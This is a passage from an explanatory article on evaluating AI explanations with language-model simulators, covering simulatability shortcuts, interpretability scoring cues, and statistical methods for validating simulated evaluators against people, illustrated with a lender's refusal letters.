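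They also ran each prompt with the class names hidden, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. This was supposed to make the language model rely on the explanations, because it can't recognise a biography as belonging to "Class_0" unless the examples or explanations show what the label stands for.

With real class names, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with and without explanations. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was solving the task directly and ignoring the concepts. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it begins "You are a classifier" and contains instructions to give the class of each text, with no mention of another program to imitate. When the class names were hidden, explanations clearly improved its score.

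The researchers ranked the methods for finding concepts by comparing them in pairs under identical conditions and counting how often each one scored higher. Non-negative matrix factorization came first, and two other methods ranked below having no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of settings for about seven dollars, a scale and cost that no study with people could approach.

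### The 2026 replication

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and looked more closely at why explanations had made so little difference. They used six datasets, new task models and four open language models as simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B). They also added two kinds of explanation, one that highlighted the words that had influenced each output and one in which a language model justified the output in a short text.

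The ranking of concept methods stayed broadly the same, with the same two at the bottom. But simulators did surprisingly well on the baseline without examples, which gives them only the task and the class names. They scored above 0.7 on several datasets, although they had no information about the task model.

Let *c* be the share of the program's correct outputs that a simulator matches and *e* the share of its errors. Since half of the texts are errors:

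score = (*c* + *e*) / 2

A simulator that always gives the true label matches all of the model's correct outputs and none of its errors, so it scores 0.5. Because the score is the average of those two match rates, a simulator that scores 0.7 must have matched at least 40% of the errors, even if it matched every correct output.

A simulator can predict the program's errors without knowing anything about the program if both misclassify the same difficult texts, or if the dataset's label is doubtful and both prefer a more sensible one. Kohli's nine models similarly shared many errors. Balancing the test therefore stops a simulator from scoring well by always classifying texts correctly, but one can still score well by making the same errors as the program.

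Poché and colleagues propose a shortcut hypothesis, that a simulator's predictions depend mainly on what it has already learned about the task, and explanations change them only slightly. Several results fit:

- Concept explanations raised the scores of Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 by only one to three percentage points in most cases. Highlighted words helped only Qwen reliably, and written justifications helped none of the three. Llama scored lower with every kind of explanation.
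- Simulators gave the same answer to 77% to 90% of texts under any two kinds of prompt, including the one with no examples or explanations.
- On film reviews from IMDB, every simulator gave the true label more than 90% of the time when it saw only the class names. Its answers matched the program's outputs only about half the time.
- Very different explanations led to the same score. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave only "Ph.D.", "Professor" and similar words as evidence against it. Both averaged 0.712.
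- Telling the simulator to reproduce another program's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

Explanations helped most on an emotion dataset, where simulators had to distinguish anger from annoyance, or admiration from approval. Direct classification is hard on this dataset, which leaves more room for an explanation to help.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. The explanations may have contained little useful information. People can also gain little from explanations, as Hase and Bansal's students did on film reviews. They too know what a positive review looks like and may rely on that knowledge. But researchers can measure how much a group of students knows beforehand, whereas they cannot infer how much a refused applicant knows from a simulator's starting knowledge.

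### An explanation that only names the classes

Poché and colleagues found that hiding the class names, which was meant to remove one shortcut, created another. They invented an explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is just the name of a class. When the names are visible, a simulator learns from it that texts classified as "surgeon" have to do with the concept "surgeon". It changed Qwen's score by only 0.002, which was not significant.

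When the class names are hidden, the same explanation links "Class_0" to "surgeon", so the simulator can translate the labels and classify the biographies as before. This explanation scored higher than every genuine one, 0.022 above the best concept method and 0.138 above the baseline, but it doesn't describe how the program works. In the lender's case, the equivalent would be to replace "accepted" and "refused" with A and B and then offer "B means refused" as the explanation.

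Removing class names from the explanations would not stop the leakage, because "teeth" and "dentistry" identify a dentist just as well. Some of the better concept methods' advantage when class names are hidden may therefore come from this leakage, but their scores alone can't show how much.

Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this kind whenever class names are hidden. They also advise researchers to:

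- include many of the task model's errors
- use several simulators and report each one's results separately
- repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each gain as well as its significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from general knowledge

The last point would matter most to the lender. A language model can guess that heavy debts count against an applicant, but is much less likely to guess that this program refuses almost everyone whose account is under a year old. If the explanations convey that rule, a simulator's predictions for new accounts should change once it has read them. A test made up of applications from people with new accounts would show whether they change.

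The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also solve more of the task without them. GPT-4o-mini also showed no gains in the original experiment, so the problem is not limited to small open models.

### Where the claimed link to people comes from

No people took the test in either experiment. To justify replacing them, *ConSim* states that results from language models correlate with results from human studies, citing the experiment by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues. But its limitations section says there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

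The cited experiment can't provide that proof. Its best models did only slightly better than random guessing, and none of its explanations were concept-based. More importantly, people in the original study predicted about equally well with both kinds of explanation, so neither kind was the more useful one for models to identify, and a model that got no benefit from either could match the human result.

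Other evidence is more direct but narrow. SimEvals agents and people benefited from the same explanations when the differences were large, but the agents were not language models and had no prior knowledge. In Kenny and colleagues' teaching task, language models' ranking of explanations roughly matched the ranking based on people's test results, but there were only three explanations to rank.

Hong and Roth make a broader form of the claim in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They justify using language models as test-takers by citing earlier research in which such models approximated human judgments. That research tested models as judges, and agreeing with people about which answer is better is a different skill from making the same predictions as people about a program. However, Hong and Roth also tested people, which the ConSim papers did not.

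### Twenty-eight people and two simulators

Hong and Roth studied a language model's explanations of its own answers. The model answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and explained each answer, either by reasoning step by step beforehand or by justifying it afterwards. The test was to predict the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it.

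Three language models wrote some of the follow-ups. For the rest, the researchers changed the question in controlled ways, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?", adding background facts, replacing a key word with a related one, or changing an assumption behind the question.

In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. The researchers told them to predict what the "robot" would say, even if they thought it was wrong. Volunteers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

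| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by language models (three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed "all", "some" and so on | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. If the 700 predictions in each phase were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human results are much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident in their predictions.

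The volunteers' comments show how this can happen. Some volunteers successfully applied a criterion stated in the explanation, while others relied on a convincing detail that did not determine the answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

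The two simulators, a weaker and a stronger language model, gained far more. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 31 points for the weaker simulator and 15 for the stronger one. Some of this gain may have come from the simulators answering more often. They first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, and before seeing explanations, the weaker one was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added facts. That is below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that declining to answer counted as an error.

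Explanations helped both people and simulators on average, but they differed in how much they gained and on which questions. People gained most on questions with added facts. The stronger simulator gained little on those because it had already done comparatively well on them. It gained much more on changes such as "all" to "some", where people improved by 2 points.

On the individual questions that people answered, the simulator's predictions matched theirs 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. If the lender had relied on the simulators, it would have expected a large improvement in applicants' understanding and might have found almost none.

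### Descriptions of a network's parts

Researchers also use simulation tests to score explanations of a neural network's internal activity. Each explanation briefly describes when a single neuron or feature becomes active. A feature here is a recurring pattern of activity across many neurons, which researchers usually find with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. If the lender's program were a language model, one of its features might become active on words about missed payments.

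A large network can have millions of features, far too many for people to describe and check. In automated interpretability, one language model writes the descriptions and another scores them, in one of three ways:

- In simulation, the scorer reads the description and predicts how active the feature is on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- In detection, the scorer reads the description and several texts, and decides which texts activate the feature.
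- In fuzzing, the texts have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Detection and fuzzing need examples on which the feature is active and others on which it is not. For fuzzing, researchers can use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected) / 2

A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, even if most of the examples are active.

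### Scoring a description without reading it

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined how public tools build these tests. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their descriptions, stores fuzzing results for the language model GPT-2 small. Its active examples are 17 tokens long, cut to put the feature's strongest activity on the ninth, or centre, token. In a random sample of 500 features, 91.3% of active examples had it there. The centre token was therefore almost always marked in active examples and almost never in inactive ones.

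The inactive examples also had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. Chen tested two simple rules that use only the marks, ignoring both the description and the text:

| Scorer or rule | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 |
| Answer yes if the centre token is marked | 0.979 |
| Answer according to the number of marks | 0.969 |

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the tool's code and inferred which version of the code had produced them. If the marks in inactive examples were in random places, the first rule would score only 0.880 and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. The second rule's result is safer because it does not depend on where those marks are. On newer data for 12 features of another model, a similar rule scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794.

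The cue can take other forms. A current version of one widely used tool always marks the same position in its inactive examples. It also draws 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature from those already shown to the model that wrote the description.

In simulation tests that OpenAI published in 2023, each neuron's file lists the five texts with the highest activity first. Predicting activity everywhere in those five texts and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the order of the texts, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. The comparison still shows that a correlation of 0.160, or even 0.227, is not by itself evidence that a description conveys anything about a neuron.

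For fuzzing, there is an exact limit to what such rules can achieve. Let *D* be the largest possible difference between active and inactive examples in how often their marks fall into some chosen set of patterns. The best rule that reads only the marks then has:

balanced accuracy = (1 + *D*) / 2

If *D* is 0, no such rule can do better than 0.5. Researchers could make *D* equal 0 by copying the marks of randomly chosen active examples onto the inactive ones. Chen derived this solution but did not build a test with it.

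### Whether the shortcuts change the results

Language models do not necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. They rarely followed the centre rule in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer (16 for each scorer). However, their accuracy tended to be higher for features on which counting marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used that cue.

To test whether shortcuts affect comparisons between features, Chen used a commercial model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. Jev predicted the activity of 49 features on Neuronpedia's examples and on longer passages cut at random positions. Its average correlation fell from 0.478 on the examples to 0.331 on the random passages, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The random passages removed the position cue but also differed in length and mix, so the cue may not account for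 the whole drop.

The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. The experiment did not show, by a criterion fixed in advance, that the position cue distorts the ranking. But it used one scorer and a small number of features, and nobody had checked that it would detect such a distortion. As with simulated ratings, comparisons may still be valid despite an error that makes the values themselves uninterpretable.

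A better control is to swap the descriptions so that each feature gets the wrong one. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's average correlation dropped from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, dropped from 0.194 to 0.019, so both evidently used the descriptions. By contrast, when Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's examples, a version that received no descriptions reached 83% of the full version's score on the same kind of data.

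The lender could also use this control. If a simulator predicts the decisions of the lender's program just as well after reading explanations from other applications, the correct explanations contributed nothing to the simulator's score. When many applicants receive nearly the same sentence, the developers would have to make sure that the swapped explanations differ from the correct ones.

These checks compare programs with rules and with other programs. *RouterInterp* went further and compared a language model's labels with people's. Its favourable result supports using a model to decide whether a text fits a description, but the comparison doesn't test whether reading the description helps someone understand the network.

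Even an accurate description may leave out what a developer most needs to know. Chen reports that Heap et al. found that features from networks with random weights, which have not learned anything, also score well on the usual metrics. Huang et al. found that a description can score well in simulation and still miss how a neuron contributes to the output. A feature described as "words about missed payments" might be active on exactly those words yet have no influence on whether the lender refuses a loan. To find out, the developers would have to switch the feature off and see whether any decisions change.

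## Checking a simulated evaluator against people

Developers who use a language model in place of a rater, participant or test-taker usually compare it with people once, find that the results look alike, and then use the model alone. In a December 2025 blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman argued that this "validate, then simulate" approach gives no good reason to trust the model in the next study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full argument.

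### Why one good match is not enough

Researchers accept several kinds of results as evidence that a model's answers match people's. The model's answers may show the same effects, with the same direction and statistical significance. The effect sizes may correlate with those from people, or readers may be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Hullman and colleagues call such evidence heuristic validation, because it makes the model look trustworthy without any statistical guarantee.

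The largest comparison they describe, by Cui et al., covered 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. If the lender's simulated evaluators behaved like this, they would confirm most real improvements to the refusal letters, but also report many improvements that applicants would not notice.

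Hullman and colleagues use two conditions from Ludwig et al. for replacing people with a model. First, the model must not have seen the study materials in training. A model may do well on a published experiment because the paper was in its training data, so its result there is weak evidence of how it will do on the lender's unpublished letters. In a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one tested the models on new scenarios.

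The second condition, that the model's errors must not change the quantity the researchers want to estimate, is harder to meet. Even small errors can change it if they are related to what the study compares. A simulator that overestimates one version of a letter and underestimates another by the same amount gets their average right but the difference between them wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami et al. in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, yet the 95% intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

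Researchers can generalise safely from a comparison if they define the full set of cases they care about, draw a random sample from it, and compare the model with people on that sample. The lender could sample from all the refusal letters it sent last year. The measured error would then apply to all of those letters, but not to letters with new wording or from a new version of the program.

### Combining people's answers with simulated ones

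Statistical calibration takes a different approach and keeps some people in every study. Researchers collect human and simulated answers for a small set of items, measure how far apart they are, and use the difference to correct a larger set of simulated answers. The best-known method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, the calculation is:

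estimate = mean simulated score on many items + mean of (human − simulated) on the shared items

Suppose the lender's simulated evaluators score 1,000 letters and the average is 0.87 of the maximum. The lender draws another 100 letters at random and shows each one to a different refused applicant, who answers one question about what would have changed the decision. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The applicants average 0.64, and the simulated evaluators average 0.86 on the same letters. The estimated share of applicants who would answer correctly is therefore 0.87 + (0.64 − 0.86) = 0.65, or about 65%.

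The method works even though the simulated score is a rating and the human score is a test result, because the simulated score only has to help predict the human one. The simulator's overall level cancels out, so the estimate would still be 0.65 if it had scored the two sets at 0.47 and 0.46.

The benefit is a smaller standard error. Let *N* be the number of letters with only a simulated score and *n* the number of shared letters. Then:

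standard error = √(variance of simulated scores / *N* + variance of the differences / *n*)

People's answers have a standard deviation of 0.48, so the 100 applicants alone give a standard error of 0.48/√100 = 0.048. If the standard deviation is 0.20 for the simulated scores and 0.40 for the differences, the combined estimate has a standard error of √(0.04/1,000 + 0.16/100), or about 0.041. Without the simulator, the lender would have needed roughly 140 applicants for the same precision. The combined estimate's 95% interval runs from 57% to 73%, and 87% is far outside it.

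### When the simulator predicts poorly

In this example, the simulated scores and the applicants' answers correlate at about 0.58. If the correlation were 0.1, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.50, and the standard error would rise to 0.051. The lender would then do better to ignore the simulator, because subtracting its scores would add more noise than it removed.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the simulator a weight, λ:

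estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean on the *N* items − simulated mean on the *n* shared items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. For an average, the weight with the smallest standard error is:

λ = *r* × (standard deviation of human answers) / (standard deviation of simulated scores × (1 + *n*/*N*))

where *r* is the correlation between the two. The table shows how many applicants the combined data would be worth in the lender's case, where 100 took part.

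| Correlation | Standard error with λ = 1 | Worth with λ = 1 | Best λ | Worth with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.041 | 140 people | 1.25 | 143 people |
| 0.35 | 0.046 | 111 people | 0.76 | 113 people |
| 0.10 | 0.051 | 90 people | 0.22 | 101 people |

Simulating more letters would add little. With a correlation of 0.58, even unlimited simulated scores and the best weight would make the estimate from the 100 applicants only as precise as one from about 150 applicants without simulation.

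Real gains have so far been close to the middle row. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska et al. added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski et al. gained up to 14% on two large surveys. The gains are small partly because people are hard to predict, and a person may answer the same question differently on another day. With gains this small, the lender might find it simpler to recruit another 13 applicants.

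### What the calculation assumes

The method makes no assumption about how good the simulator is, but it makes several about the data. The shared letters and the other letters must come from the same population, or researchers must know how to reweight them. If the lender tested only its shortest letters with people, it would apply the simulator's error on short letters to letters of every length. The applicants must also represent the people the lender wants to draw conclusions about.

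Researchers must correct the simulator with answers that were not used to develop it. If the developers try 30 prompts and keep the one whose answers best match those of these 100 applicants, the remaining difference will look smaller than it would with new applicants. The standard errors above treat the answers as independent. If 20 applicants had answered five questions each, the effective sample size would be smaller than 100.

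The guarantees hold for large samples. In a single small study, the estimated correction can be far off, and so can λ if researchers estimate it from the same few people. The corrected estimate also measures understanding only as well as the human data does. If the lender used human ratings in place of test answers, it would get a good estimate of the average rating rather than of understanding.

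### Tests for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, people who label or rate items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the missing person did. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

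Suppose three applicants rate 100 of the lender's letters. To compare the model with the first applicant, researchers check which of the two gave each letter a rating closer to those of the other two applicants. The model is at least as close as the first applicant on 68 letters, and the applicant is at least as close as the model on 70 (ties count for both). Because the model is much cheaper, the test allows it to be worse by a margin ε. The model wins the comparison if its share of letters is significantly higher than the applicant's share minus ε. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the applicants, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

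If the results are similar for all three applicants, the model passes with ε = 0.2 but not with ε = 0.1. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Developers could make a model pass by choosing a large ε, or by choosing careless annotators who are easy to match. Calderon and colleagues warn about weak annotators and ask users to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

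Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and on nine of ten datasets at least one passed the test with some form of prompting. But a poor evaluator can pass when most ratings are near the top of the scale. When people rated the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, they gave a 5 in 89% of cases. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly 5s passed, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Similarly, if applicants rated nearly every letter completely understandable, a simulated evaluator that did the same could pass but would not help find the bad letters. They also offer a version of the test that adjusts for such imbalance.

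The original test needs the same people to rate every item, which is demanding for refused applicants. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and calculates how much the agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by at most 0.06.

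In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. Results varied widely by task, from every model passing at judging opinions in restaurant reviews to none passing at judging persuasiveness. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the allowance grows as people disagree more. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

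A model can also pass by matching the majority's ratings. If most applicants find a letter clear but those with little experience of credit do not, a model that rates it as the majority does may pass easily. Omar and colleagues recommend testing each group separately when the differences matter, which requires at least three ratings per letter from every group.

Neither test checks whether the human labels are right. This is reasonable for many tasks, because people's judgment defines the correct label. But when the labels are ratings of understanding, like those Truss and colleagues collected, a pass means only that the model can supply more such ratings. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are numbers, the ideal model for their test always gives the annotators' average rating, however far that is from what they really understand.

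The lender could instead use applicants' answers to comprehension questions as the labels. To pass, a model would then have to choose the same wrong answers as applicants, so a model that answered everything correctly might fail.

### A validation study for the 87% system

The lender should first write down a testable claim, such as "When the simulated evaluators score one kind of letter higher than another, more refused applicants who read the higher-scoring kind can say what would have changed the decision." "Our simulated evaluators measure interpretability" is too vague to test. The testable claim is about how explanation methods rank. Claims about individual letters, or about the exact share of applicants who understand, need different evidence from the same study.

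To test comprehension, evaluators could predict whether the program would accept a refused application after a given change, with the changes chosen so that it accepts half of the altered versions. The explanation must not contain the answer, and a control that reveals only the outcome labels would help detect leakage.

The explanations need to range from good to deliberately wrong. If they are all similar, even an excellent simulator's scores will show little relationship with comprehension. A wrong explanation should be as short and fluent as the right one. For example, it could cite the repayments when the program relied on the age of the account. Participants should see invented applications, not their own, and learn afterwards which explanations were false. One group should see the decisions without explanations. Kenny and colleagues also recommend such a control in any ranking, and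 recommend measuring people and models by the same outcome.

The lender might take 60 decisions and use 20 of them to choose the model, prompt and number of runs. Once those settings are final, the simulated evaluators score the letters for the other 40. The lender then recruits 400 refused applicants who have no connection with the developers and assigns 80 to each of five conditions. Each applicant answers questions about ten decisions, so 20 people answer each question in each condition. Applicants who receive explanations also rate them before answering. This lets the lender check whether the simulator predicts ratings, test results, both or neither.

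The results might look like this:

| Explanation | Applicants' correct answers | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | – |
| "Your application did not meet our criteria" | 55% | 0.62 |
| Current sentence | 63% | 0.87 |
| Current sentence with the repayment limit | 72% | 0.91 |
| Fluent but wrong reason | 46% | 0.88 |

The simulated scores ranked the three truthful letters in the right order. But they ranked the false letter above the current sentence, although the false letter left applicants worse off than no explanation. The lender could use such an evaluator to choose between letters it has already checked for faithfulness, but not to show that a letter is safe to send.

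If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, each percentage in the table would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is precise enough to compare the methods. The result for a single letter would be based on 20 answers and have a standard error of about 11 points, so the lender could learn little about any one letter. It could still calculate how well the simulated scores predict comprehension across the 40 letters within each method.

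The lender should report both kinds of result. If it pooled all the letters, a simulator that only identified the uninformative letter as bad could produce a respectable correlation without identifying which of the current letters confuse people. If it reported only the methods, it would have just four pairs of numbers, which could easily correlate by chance.

Even a good result would come from only one program and one set of letters. Relying only on the simulator after that would be another case of "validate, then simulate". For each new version, the lender could instead test about 100 new applicants and combine their answers with the simulated scores, as in the calculation above.

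### Uses that need no substitution

Some uses of simulated people are safer because nobody treats the answers as evidence about real people. *UnexpectedParrots* (October 2026) is a tool for finding faults in a study before it starts. It creates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds, has them answer the study's questions, and searches the reasoning they produce before answering for signs that they interpreted a question differently.

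In one of its examples, a survey asks how much people trust scientists to give accurate information. A scientist who answers is rating a group she belongs to, while somebody who considers science politicised is answering a question about politics. Both may choose the same point on the scale, so the answers alone would not reveal that they read the question differently. The personas do not have to be realistic to be useful here, because a question with several incompatible readings is a bad question regardless of who came up with them.

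The lender's comprehension test could benefit from clearer questions. "Would the program accept her if her repayments were halved?" might mean that the applicant has paid off half her debts or spread the same debts over twice as long. If the program treats these cases differently, some applicants will answer incorrectly because the question is ambiguous, rather than because the explanation is unclear.

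The tool produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than pilot studies with people did, at a similar or lower cost, and 12 experienced researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful. Pilot studies with people are still needed because a language model's stated reasoning does not always explain its answer, and simulated participants cannot show how many applicants would misread a question.

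Researchers can also use simulations to decide which explanations to test first, but this is riskier when the real differences are small. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both errors involved smaller effects. Researchers could also have a language model invent datasets under different assumptions. The lender could find out, for example, whether 80 applicants per group would be enough if explanations helped only people who already knew something about credit.

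### What to disclose

Calderon and colleagues ask anyone who uses their test to describe the annotators, their expertise, training and instructions, and to report how well they agreed. Users should also justify ε, name all the models they compared, and give the results for each. An interpretability score from simulated evaluators needs further details:

- the model and its version, the full prompt including any persona, the temperature, and the number of runs
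- the question, the scale, the number of answers at each point, and the formula for the percentage
- how the developers chose the decisions, and whether they used any of them to adjust the prompt
- who the human participants were, how the developers recruited them, and whether they gave ratings or took a test
- the results for people and for the simulator separately, with the no-explanation baseline and intervals that allow for repeated answers
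- any changes to the task model, the explanations or the simulator since the comparison with people

For the lender, the main result could read: "Simulated evaluators gave 1,000 refusal letters an average score of 0.87. Of 100 refused applicants who each read one additional letter, 64 correctly said what would have changed the decision. Combining both sources, we estimate that 65% of such applicants would answer correctly (95% interval 57% to 73%), compared with 55% in a separate group that saw no explanation."
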